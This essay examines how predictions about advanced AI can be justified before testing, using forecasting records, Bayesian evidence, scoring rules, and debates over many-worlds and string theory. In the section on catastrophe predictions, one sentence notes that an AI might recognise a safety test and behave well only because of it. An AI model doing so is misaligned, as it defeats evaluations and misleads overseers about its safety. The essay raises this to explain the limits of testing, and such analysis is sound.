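# How predictions about advanced AI can be justified before they can be tested

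## Why predictions about advanced AI are hard to test, and what can count as evidence

Predictions about advanced AI concern systems that do not exist yet. Some give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Others concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all such work, and whether anyone could control it. Researchers have made such predictions since the 1950s and still disagree. Nobody can check most of these predictions for years, so anyone who wants to rely on one now needs another reason to accept it, such as the forecaster's record or the quality of the theory behind it. Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about such reasons well before there were computers.

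In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management decisions, that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon had written the speech with Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, and the journal *Operations Research* printed it in early 1958. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the chess forecast with three others for the same decade: that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, that one would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Simon and Newell had reasons for their confidence, because by 1957 one program was finding proofs of theorems, another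 played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois was composing in the counterpoint of Palestrina.

The chess deadline passed with no computer champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years after the speech, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Computer History Museum, *Defeating the World Chess Champion*). The next year, the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to Simon for a citation, and their exchange is preserved in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the chess forecast combined a milestone with a date, and Simon was presumably grading the milestone. The predictions about the theorem and the music are harder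 to grade, since someone has to decide what counts as important or beautiful.

Other forecasters did not do obviously better. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a time for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that such AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and the waiting times in those failed predictions followed much the same pattern as in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular belief that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the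 forecaster's expected lifespan.

One of the audit's main findings, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others counted as experts in one row and as non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years out. The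 data are too limited to show which group deserves more trust. After the correction, the predictions still vary widely, and outside the last group they still tend to cluster 10 to 25 years ahead.

### Why feedback is slow or missing

Armstrong and Sotala expected AI predictions to be poor before they looked at any data, because research on expert judgement suggests that experts do well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2015 had to wait 25 years to check a single prediction. Armstrong and two co-authors later studied five famous predictions. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement, as Armstrong reports in his summary, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

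Forecasters also have little to compare AGI with. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress that comes from more money and labour, from insight. People forecast grind tolerably well. Video game studios, for example, usually miss their announced release dates by a modest amount, because many games have come before. Hardly anyone tries to predict when a major mathematical conjecture will be proved. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2012 even though everybody knew what statement needed proving. If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, forecasters do not even know what has to be discovered. A forecast that extrapolates from computing power therefore needs an argument that computing power is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters left that argument out.

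A forecast can also change its own outcome. Karl Popper's lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) has an epigraph from Anthony Trollope about a Mr. Turnbull, who had predicted evil consequences and was now doing his best to bring them about. A confident prediction that AGI is near may draw money and talent into the field and so bring the date forward. A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If companies heed it and the harm never comes, the warning looks like a false alarm, and no one can rerun history without it to see whether the harm would have happened.

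Predictions of catastrophe are even harder to test. Aviation regulators can set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours partly because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI has no such base rates, and that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might harm a whole civilisation. Passing a milder test is weaker evidence of safety for an advanced AI system than for an aircraft, because the AI might recognise the test and behave well for that reason. If the predicted event is human extinction, nobody would be left afterwards to check the forecasts or learn from them.

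### How much an observation should change a belief

Slow feedback still leaves some evidence. A test result or an accident this year can bear on a claim about 2040, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the effect. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one chance that the hypothesis is true for every four that it is false. Then:

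posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior odds are its odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, someone gives odds of 1 to 4 that AI will be able to run a research laboratory unaided by 2035. A new model then passes a demanding test of experimental planning. This person thinks there was an 80% chance that a model would have passed by now if the prediction is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%.

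Statisticians often measure evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit in favor of a hypothesis doubles its odds, two bits quadruple them, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024. Bits from separate observations add up if the observations are independent once we fix whether the hypothesis is true. Ten news stories about the same test result are not independent in this way, so they don't provide ten times the evidence of one story.

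The example also shows how people can agree about the evidence and still assign very different probabilities to the hypothesis. A second person who began at 1% and accepts the same likelihood ratio ends just below 4%. A third person may dispute the ratio because they thought the model had a 70% chance of passing even if the hypothesis is false. Their ratio is 80 to 70, which is about a fifth of a bit of evidence. Much of the argument over AI progress seems to be of this last sort, where both sides saw the result but disagree about how surprising it should have been.

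The habit that Armstrong and Sotala found seems to do poorly by this measure. Suppose a forecaster would have answered "twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010, whatever the state of the field. That answer is about as probable when AGI is distant as when it is close, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the answer provides almost no bits of evidence. If AGI arrives and the forecaster has kept giving the same answer for long enough, one of the forecasts will still be right.

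### Scoring forecasters

One way to assess a prediction that can't yet be tested is to check how well the forecaster has done on other questions. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. *Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game* compares two perfectly calibrated weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first gives a 50% chance of rain every day, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The second does help, because it gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one.

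The Brier score separates the two. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/t) × Σ (c − a)²

Here t is the number of forecasts, c is the probability given, and a is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Both measures need many resolved questions. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calculates a Brier score of 0.218 for ten forecasts of whether a stock would finish higher, a little better than 0.25. But both the forecasts and the outcomes in that example were randomly generated. Such random forecasts average about 0.33, yet over ten questions roughly one random forecaster in five will beat 0.25 by luck. Over a hundred questions, almost none will. Calibration also takes many questions to measure. Of twenty events given a 70% chance,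 a calibrated forecaster expects 14 to happen, but 12 or 16 would be unremarkable, and forecasts at other probabilities, such as 10% and 90%, have to be checked in the same way.

A score also depends on how hard the questions were. The essay *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* gives the example of a forecaster who boasts of a score of 0.085 on the forecasting site Metaculus. That number means little until someone compares it with other scores on the same questions.

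Few long-range questions about AI, easy or hard, have been resolved. Forecasters have track records on questions that resolve within months, but relying on those records assumes that skill over months carries over to decades. A single outcome is also weak evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain year, another gives 1%, and the year passes without one. The first gave that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the likelihood ratio favoring the second is 1.1, or about a seventh of a bit. That is so little evidence that both can reasonably keep forecasting as before.

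### Predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards

When forecasters have no track record, people examine the theory behind the forecast instead. Popper asked what makes a theory scientific, and his answer grew out of his experiences in 1919. That year in Vienna, he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper thought the case didn't fit Adler's theory, but Adler immediately attributed it to feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child. Popper could not think of any behaviour that would have contradicted the theory. According to the theory, a man who drowns a child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies saving a child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse,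 and astronomers would have refuted it if they had found no shift in 1919. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would conflict with it.

Bayes' rule partly explains why this matters. If sixteen outcomes are equally likely as far as anyone can tell, a theory that fits all of them equally well gives each a probability of 1/16, which is no better than chance. A theory that permits only one outcome gives it a probability of 1, and any of the other fifteen would refute the theory. Because it takes that risk, its odds relative to the first theory rise by a factor of 16, or four bits, if the permitted outcome happens.

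Nothing anyone could observe by any given year would contradict the prediction that "AGI will arrive some day". Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 could be proved false, at least once people agree on the rules of the test. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting such testable claims from looser arguments, even though the extracted claim is usually weaker than the original. A forecaster can still make a testable claim untestable by reinterpreting it after it fails, which Popper accused the followers of Marx of doing. But Popper did not think that falsifiability settled what is true. He allowed that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth and thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. An untestable claim about superintelligence may also be true, but observation cannot give it much support.

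Philosophers disagree about whether timing also matters. The question is whether a fact supports a theory more when the theory predicted it in advance than when the theory accounts for it after it is known, which is called retrodiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". He reasoned that if the wave theory of light already matches most of light's known behavior, one more match is no great surprise, and some rival that nobody has thought of might match equally well. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

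Most people find Whewell's side intuitive, and Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, uses an analogy to explain why. One boy shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bullseye. His brother shoots at a bare barn, then paints a bullseye round the arrow. Only the first boy deserves credit for archery. But Lipton thinks the analogy fails because it tests the archer, whereas scientists want to know about the theory. Known facts would have refuted the theory just as surely as new ones if they had come out differently. On this view, only the logical relation between theory and evidence counts, not when someone thought of the theory. The philosopher Colin Howson supported this view with a simple case. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that 60% are black, and proposes that about 60% of all the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it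 comes straight from them.

Lipton nevertheless sides with Whewell, for a reason that has more to do with people than with logic. A theorist who already knows the answer can add complications and exceptions until the theory fits, perhaps without noticing. Someone who has yet to learn the answer does not know which ones to add. Doctors run double-blind trials for a similar reason, because a doctor who does not know which patients received the drug cannot skew their assessments towards the result they hope for.

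Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known facts is a fault only if nothing guarded against overfitting. Real data contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters will fit the noise as well as the pattern, which makes its next predictions worse. Statisticians call this overfitting and have ways to penalise it. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model assigns to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. When anyone can inspect two theories and compute these scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. A successful advance prediction matters when no one can do this, because it is a sign that the theory was not overfitted.

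This seems the best answer to the dispute, and it makes advance prediction matter more for AI than for much of physics. Theories about advanced AI are mostly arguments in ordinary language, and nobody can count the adjustable parameters in such an argument. An explanation of AI's progress written afterwards may contain a dozen of them.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what a run of advance predictions can establish. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The two lists are identical, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Each correct prediction of a fair coin toss is one bit of evidence that the person has a reliable method rather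 than guessing, and 99 bits would outweigh nearly any initial doubt. The first person's recital provides no such evidence, because they had already seen the results. The second person's successes directly support the reliability of their method, and through it their prediction for the hundredth toss.

A known fact can count almost as a prediction if the theorist did not build the theory around it. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's theory accounted for it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, follows the usual view that Einstein still predicted the oddity in the relevant sense, since it seems to have played no part in constructing the theory. Dellsén also sees an advantage in old data, because nobody can have faked them to suit a hypothesis that did not exist yet. That protection is missing when a company forecasts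 how well its own model will score and then runs the test itself.

### Belief, investigation and action

Popper said explicitly that he was not asking when a theory is true or acceptable. Arguments about advanced AI should be equally clear about which question they address, because "should we take this seriously?" can mean at least three things.

Asking whether a prediction about advanced AI is justified can mean asking how probable it is. The answer depends on the evidence so far and, where tests are missing, on more disputed considerations, such as whether a theory's simplicity counts in its favour and how far to move towards the view of an equally informed person who disagrees.

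We can also ask which hypotheses are worth investigating, and an improbable one may deserve more work than a probable one. A hypothesis with a 5% chance of being true can deserve a research programme if a cheap experiment would yield several bits of evidence for or against it, while a claim that everyone already accepts may deserve none. Mill had doubts about prediction, but he thought conjectures were indispensable to science because they suggest which experiments to try. Simon and Newell's forecast was a bad guide to what computers would be doing in 1967, but a rather good guide to what researchers could usefully work on.

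Deciding what to do also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction, which philosophers call inductive risk. Navaie proposes that people should demand more evidence for a safety claim the more severe and irreversible the failure it is meant to rule out. That puts a heavy burden on a developer who says that a powerful system is safe. It is less clear how much evidence someone who wants to stop the system from being built should have to provide, since losing medical advances would also be a harm. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and still disagree about a ban, because they disagree about how much harm the ban would do and whether it would work.

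## Many-worlds and string theory: accepting a theory before it can be tested

Some physicists accept theories that no experiment has favored over their rivals. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics has made the same predictions as its main rival in every experiment so far, and its supporters accept it largely because they find it simpler. String theory might describe all the forces of nature in a single theory, and many of its experts trust it although nobody has been able to test it. Defenders of both have tried to explain what could justify accepting a theory without a decisive experiment.

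### Many-worlds and the length of a theory

Quantum mechanics describes an electron with a wavefunction, which can combine several possibilities, such as passing through the left slit in a screen and passing through the right. Under Schrödinger's equation, which governs how the wavefunction changes, all the possibilities persist. Yet a physicist who measures the electron's position always finds it in one place. The traditional explanation, associated with the Copenhagen interpretation, is that measurement collapses the wavefunction, leaving only one possibility. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction never collapses. Schrödinger's equation also applies to the detector and the physicist, so the wavefunction comes to contain one version of the physicist for each possible result. These versions quickly stop affecting one another, through a process called decoherence, and each sees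 a single result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that many-worlds is overwhelmingly more probable than collapse. His essay *The Dilemma*, on the website Read the Sequences, presents the case as a conflict between the scientific method and probability theory. Scientists learn to replace an old theory only after the new one has correctly predicted something new. Many-worlds has not done that, so physicists who decline to adopt it are following the rules, but Yudkowsky concluded that the rules give the wrong answer here.

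At first sight simplicity counts against many-worlds, because Occam's razor warns against multiplying entities and the theory has an enormous number of worlds. *Decoherence is Simple* answers that the razor applies to what a theory has to specify, and not to everything that follows from it. People once invoked the razor against the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies, because of all the extra stars, and they were wrong. To make simplicity a number, Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction. Imagine writing each theory as a computer program that outputs its predictions. If the program is L bits long, then:

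prior probability = 2^(−L)

Each additional bit of program length halves a theory's probability, because for every yes-or-no detail there is an equally detailed alternative with that detail reversed. Memory use and running time carry no penalty. A program for collapse needs Schrödinger's equation plus code for when and how collapse happens, while Yudkowsky claims that many-worlds needs only the equation. If the extra code takes 20 bits, many-worlds starts with odds of about a million to one over collapse. As long as both theories predict the same results, every experiment has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds don't change.

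Yudkowsky wrote that one could write out the two programs and count the lines, but he didn't do so, and it would be harder than it sounds. A reader commenting under *The Dilemma* pointed out that the count depends on the programming language. Mathematicians have proved that switching languages changes the length of every program by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount could easily be more than 20 bits. Solomonoff induction also rates programs by how well they predict a sequence of observations, so a program that simulates every branch needs extra code to pick out what one observer sees, with the right frequencies. Yudkowsky acknowledges one related puzzle, which is why measurements with two possible outcomes don't all look like fair coin tosses. A defender of many-worlds can fairly reply that the collapse program has to produce random results as well, so it isn't obvious which program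 is shorter.

A more basic objection is that two programs with identical predictions may be the same hypothesis. Physicists can write classical mechanics in Lagrange's form or in Hamilton's, and it would be odd to call one more probable because its code is shorter. Many physicists similarly treat collapse as a step in a calculation rather than an event in the world, and on that view there is no additional process to penalise. If collapse is a real event, however, it should eventually show up in experiments. *When Science Can't Help* (2008) notes that physicists could in principle test whether large objects stay in combined states, given extreme cold, great precision and a clear stretch of interstellar space.

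The comparison also leaves out other rivals. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction guides them. Another approach treats the wavefunction as a record of someone's expectations. A second reader of *The Dilemma* observed that the founders of this approach, Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, are radical Bayesians who reject many-worlds. Even if the odds against collapse were a million to one, we would learn nothing from that about the odds against either of these rivals. Yudkowsky answers the objection about the number of worlds and gives a good reason to doubt a literal collapse, but his argument doesn't justify near-certainty about many-worlds.

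### Reasoning ahead of experiment

Yudkowsky used physics to make a point about when people may trust their own reasoning. *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008) explains the demand for experiments as a safeguard against human bias. Scientists grow attached to their theories, so the scientific community agrees that whoever makes a new prediction and gets it right wins the argument. This gives stubborn scientists a reason to run tests that could prove them wrong, which makes the community more reliable than its members.

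Yudkowsky thinks this safeguard has a drawback, because some claims will matter a great deal later but can't easily be tested now. His main example in *When Science Can't Help* is cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can revive them. Nobody has revived a frozen person, but this is hardly any evidence against cryonics, because nobody would expect to manage it with present technology even if cryonics will eventually work. Doctors could test a new drug straight away, by contrast, and a drug that worked would probably show results. The essay mentions AI only in passing, although in one bleak joke scientists have to give up a theory because the experiment wiped out their species. When *The Dilemma* appeared, the reader whose question had prompted it replied that the connection to AGI safety was still not obvious.

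Yudkowsky's favourite example of someone judging a theory well before it was tested is Einstein, who supposedly said that if the 1919 eclipse had contradicted general relativity, he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) defends this confidence with a calculation. Picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that a wrong hypothesis passes only once in a million times provides about 20 bits, so it would still leave around a hundred candidates. *Faster Than Science* (2008) applies the same reasoning to a space of about four billion equations. Raising one equation from an equal share of the probability to 10% takes about 29 bits, while going from 10% to 90% takes only six more. On this view, scientists need most of the evidence just to choose which equation to test. Einstein must have had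 a lot of evidence to think of the right equations at all, and it would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to think of them and no more.

One commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance*, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Hanson, objected that most theorists believe they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein may simply have been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that he had picked Einstein because Einstein had already been "lucky" once by then. Another commenter said that people often propose complex theories that turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky answered that they don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one, and that even if the ratio were ten to one, the successful theorists must have had massive evidence. That seems right, but it undermines the defence of Einstein's confidence. If ten out of eleven confident theorists are wrong, an outsider should give the next one about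 a 9% chance of being right, or somewhat more after an earlier success like Einstein's. The few remaining bits of evidence usually come from an experiment, so the calculation is a good reason to test competent theorists' ideas but a poor reason to believe them before they are tested.

Einstein's armchair reasoning about gravity drew on a great many earlier experiments, through the laws they had established. According to *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he inferred what a law of gravity should look like from the form of the laws physicists already knew. A reader of *Einstein's Arrogance* listed the requirements, including that the equations hold in every coordinate system, conserve energy and momentum, and agree with Newton's theory in ordinary conditions. Together with a restriction on the form of the equations, these leave only one adjustable number. Einstein still needed about ten years to work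 this out. Yudkowsky warns that the people we remember are mostly those for whom this kind of reasoning worked.

Accepting a theory before it can be tested has often failed. In 1867 William Thomson proposed that atoms were whirlpools in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought filled space. Many British physicists found the idea beautiful and worked on it for about twenty years. By the early 1890s most of them had given it up because it had not produced the physical results they expected, though no experiment had clearly refuted it. In 1903 Albert Michelson still thought it "ought to be true even if it is not".

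### Which virtues indicate truth

Supporters of many-worlds often compare it to Copernicus's astronomy. The blog post *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) quotes the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who likens physicists' reluctance to accept many-worlds to Galileo refusing to believe that the Earth goes round the sun. Aaronson disputes the comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. Even if the comparison holds, it is less encouraging than it sounds, because simplicity did not clearly favour Copernicus.

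The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made this point in a 1973 lecture, "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice". He listed five virtues of a good theory. It should agree with observation (accuracy), and with itself and other accepted theories (consistency). It should also have consequences beyond the facts it was designed to explain (scope), bring order to seemingly unrelated phenomena (simplicity), and lead scientists to new findings (fruitfulness). Kuhn thought that scientists share these values but can reasonably apply them in different ways. For example, calculating a planet's position took about as much work in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's older one. But to explain roughly why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed only one circle per planet, while Ptolemy needed two. Copernicus's theory was therefore simpler by only one of these measures,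 and Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time.

Some of these virtues are clearly connected to truth. An inaccurate or self-contradictory theory must be wrong somewhere. A theory with wide scope has had more chances to fail, unless someone adjusted it separately for each fact. Simplicity also matters when it means having few adjustable parameters, because that reduces the risk of overfitting. It is much harder to see why neat-looking equations should be more likely to be true.

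Fruitfulness is often a reason to work on a theory without being a reason to believe it. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) gives several reasons to work on a theory that don't make it more probable. A young physicist may join the most popular programme because it offers the best job prospects, and a field may sensibly develop the theory it already has before starting a long search for others. Dawid adds that the best reason to spend a career on a theory is still that it is likely to be right, so physicists eventually have to judge how likely that is.

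Physicists nevertheless trust elegance, and the philosopher James McAllister tries to explain why in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). He argues that scientists come to find beautiful whatever features their successful theories have had, a process he calls aesthetic induction. A theory in an unfamiliar style looks ugly at first, and scientists learn to like the style if it keeps succeeding. Astronomers had long preferred circular orbits, for example, and disliked Kepler's ellipses until their accuracy won them over. If McAllister is right, a theory's beauty is some evidence for it, because scientists' taste reflects what has worked before. Taste is least reliable when the correct theory is of a new kind. Einstein's inference from the form of known laws was a more careful version of the same habit, applied in a case where the old pattern happened to continue.

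The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that taste has misled particle physicists for decades. In the standard theory of particles, the mass of the Higgs boson seems to depend on an extremely precise cancellation between large numbers. Many physicists found this unnatural and preferred theories that avoided it. The favourite was supersymmetry, which gives every known type of particle a partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners, but it has found none, though it did find the Higgs boson in 2012. Hossenfelder objects that physicists had no grounds for calling the observed values of nature's constants improbable, because nobody knows how probable the different possible values are. One disappointment can't show that a sense of beauty is worthless. But members of a field learn their taste from the same successes, so their agreement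 that a theory is elegant is little more evidence than one member's judgement.

### Dawid's three arguments for string theory

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Rickles (2010) writes in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* that its distinctive numerical predictions concern scales that no conceivable experiment could reach. Physicists first developed the theory to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, but it described that force poorly. Among other faults, it implied a massless particle that nobody had seen. In the 1970s Joël Scherk and John Schwarz, and independently Tamiaki Yoneya, realised that a quantum theory of gravity would need such a particle, and they proposed using string theory to describe gravity instead.

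Rickles thinks that much of physicists' trust in string theory comes from its success in mathematics. His main example is mirror symmetry, in which two spaces with different shapes produce the same physics. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three colleagues used it to count certain curves in a six-dimensional space. Their answer differed from one that two mathematicians had computed, and the mathematicians then found a mistake in their own program. Rickles argues that such successes would be surprising if the physical principles behind the theory were wrong. Dawid is not convinced, because this doesn't explain why a theory that produces good mathematics should also describe nature. Nineteenth-century mathematicians, for example, found spaces of many dimensions fruitful partly because such spaces went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

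Dawid does not accept elegance as evidence either. Nobody has a clear way to measure it, and a physicist who judges a theory by its elegance is looking only at the theory, not at the world. He therefore looks for evidence in how the research has gone. He calls the result non-empirical confirmation, and by confirmation he means only an increase in the probability that a theory is viable. A theory is viable if its predictions would agree with all the data that anyone could collect within some range, such as experiments up to a certain energy.

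Dawid's no-alternatives argument relies on scientists having searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem and found none. The argument from unexpected explanatory connections applies when a theory developed for one problem turns out to solve others. According to the meta-inductive argument, if similar theories in the field have usually passed their tests, the new one probably will too.

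All three observations would be less surprising if few theories could fit the existing data while differing about future experiments. A search for rivals would then usually fail, and the theory that scientists do find would have a good chance of being right. Having few possible theories would also explain the unexpected connections. If a field has ten problems and only one possible theory, that theory has to solve all ten, including the nine that physicists weren't trying to solve. With thousands of possible theories, there would be no particular reason to expect this.

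### What a failed search can show

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first of these arguments into a theorem. Let T be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and let F be the fact that nobody has found an alternative. Y is the unknown number of alternatives, and D is the difficulty of finding one, which also covers how clever and well equipped the scientists are. The theorem gives conditions under which:

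P(T | F) > P(T)

The theory is more probable after a failed search for alternatives than before it. The proof uses five assumptions. First, if we already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would not change the theory's probability. Second, the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem. Third, more alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely. Fourth, more alternatives never make it more likely that scientists already have the right theory. Fifth, for at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number lowers both the chance of a failed search and the chance that the theory is right. The failed search therefore makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, in which case the theory is more likely to be right. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives,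 so long as that isn't certain.

The theorem shows that a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability, but not by how much. Suppose a theory has a 20% chance of having no alternatives and an 80% chance of having ten. It is 90% likely to be right if there are none and 10% likely if there are ten, so its starting probability is 26%. If the problem is easy enough that a search would miss all ten alternatives only 25% of the time, a failed search raises the theory's probability to 50%. If the problem is so hard that a search would miss them all 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 27%. For someone who starts out thinking the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, a failed search raises the theory's probability from 26% to 34% and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 70%, which is a slightly larger proportional increase. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge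 that this can happen, and that different scientists can reasonably choose different numbers.

Critics have mostly questioned how much the proof achieves, rather than the proof itself. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that it cannot persuade an empiricist who did not already accept this kind of confirmation. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, strengthened the theorem by showing that the number of alternatives need not be independent of the difficulty. Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argued that the theory gains much support only if the starting probabilities for the number of alternatives are implausibly convenient. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a research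 field with a record of success. The reply may well be correct, but it means that a failed search for alternatives adds little support without that record.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a broader worry, the problem of unconceived alternatives. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (Muntean, 2022) summarises it as the idea that trust in a current theory should weaken if there are rivals that scientists cannot think of. Newton's theory of gravity had no serious competitor for most of two centuries, and nobody in 1800 could have described general relativity. Dawid's emphasis on viability answers part of this worry. Newton's theory was wrong, but it agreed with almost everything astronomers could measure in 1800, so it was reasonable to trust it within that range. The example is less reassuring for string theorists, who hope for a theory that holds at energies far beyond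 any that physicists have explored.

Scientists also have to decide what counts as an alternative. Dawid and colleagues leave this largely to the scientific community, but they treat theories with identical predictions as one theory, so a failed search for alternatives could not help anyone choose between many-worlds and a version of Copenhagen that predicts the same results. Leaving the decision to the community is awkward when the community is divided. Most cosmologists explain the motions of galaxies by dark matter, while a small group prefers to modify the laws of motion or gravity, an approach called MOND. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) take the majority's scepticism about MOND as the starting point for a study of how scientists assess theories. Someone who accepts that scepticism may see no good alternative to dark matter, but a supporter of MOND will say that one has existed for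 decades.

### The conditions Dawid's arguments need

Dawid agrees that none of his three arguments is strong on its own. A failed search for alternatives may only show that the scientists weren't clever or persistent enough. A good record elsewhere in the field means little unless the new theory resembles the ones that succeeded. Unexpected connections may exist because the problems themselves are related, in which case a different theory might have revealed them too.

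Each argument can repair a weakness in another. If theories without known alternatives have usually passed their tests, scientists in that field are probably not just bad at finding alternatives. Because physicists have found no alternative to string theory, the relevant record is that of earlier theories that also had no known rivals when physicists tested them. String theory is much harder and less well understood than its predecessors, so a critic can doubt whether their record applies to it. Dawid answers that the unexpected connections show that physicists understand the subject well enough for the comparison to be fair. He therefore thinks string theory needs all three arguments together.

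Dawid's best example of success is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s physicists were confident in the general mechanism, though not in any detailed version of it, because they could find no other explanation that fitted the data. They found the boson at the collider in 2012. Supersymmetry is an obvious case to set against this one. A defender of Dawid could exclude it from the record because physicists had proposed other ways to avoid the unnatural cancellation, so it never had a strong no-alternatives argument. That may be fair, but it would be more convincing if someone had listed the qualifying theories before the collider started running.

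The theory must also make predictions that could in principle fail, even if nobody can yet work them out or test them. Dawid's definition of viability requires this, since a theory that predicts nothing would trivially agree with all possible data. And experiments must have confirmed similar theories in the same field, because the meta-inductive argument relies on that record. Physicists had such a record when they trusted the Higgs mechanism, because the rest of the standard theory of particles had passed many tests. Even so, Dawid says that no science has yet produced a case of conclusive non-empirical confirmation, and he does not expect physics to produce one. In a field where no comparable theory has been tested, a long search that finds no rivals may only mean that nobody has had the right idea yet.

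## The dispute between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky over expected utility theory

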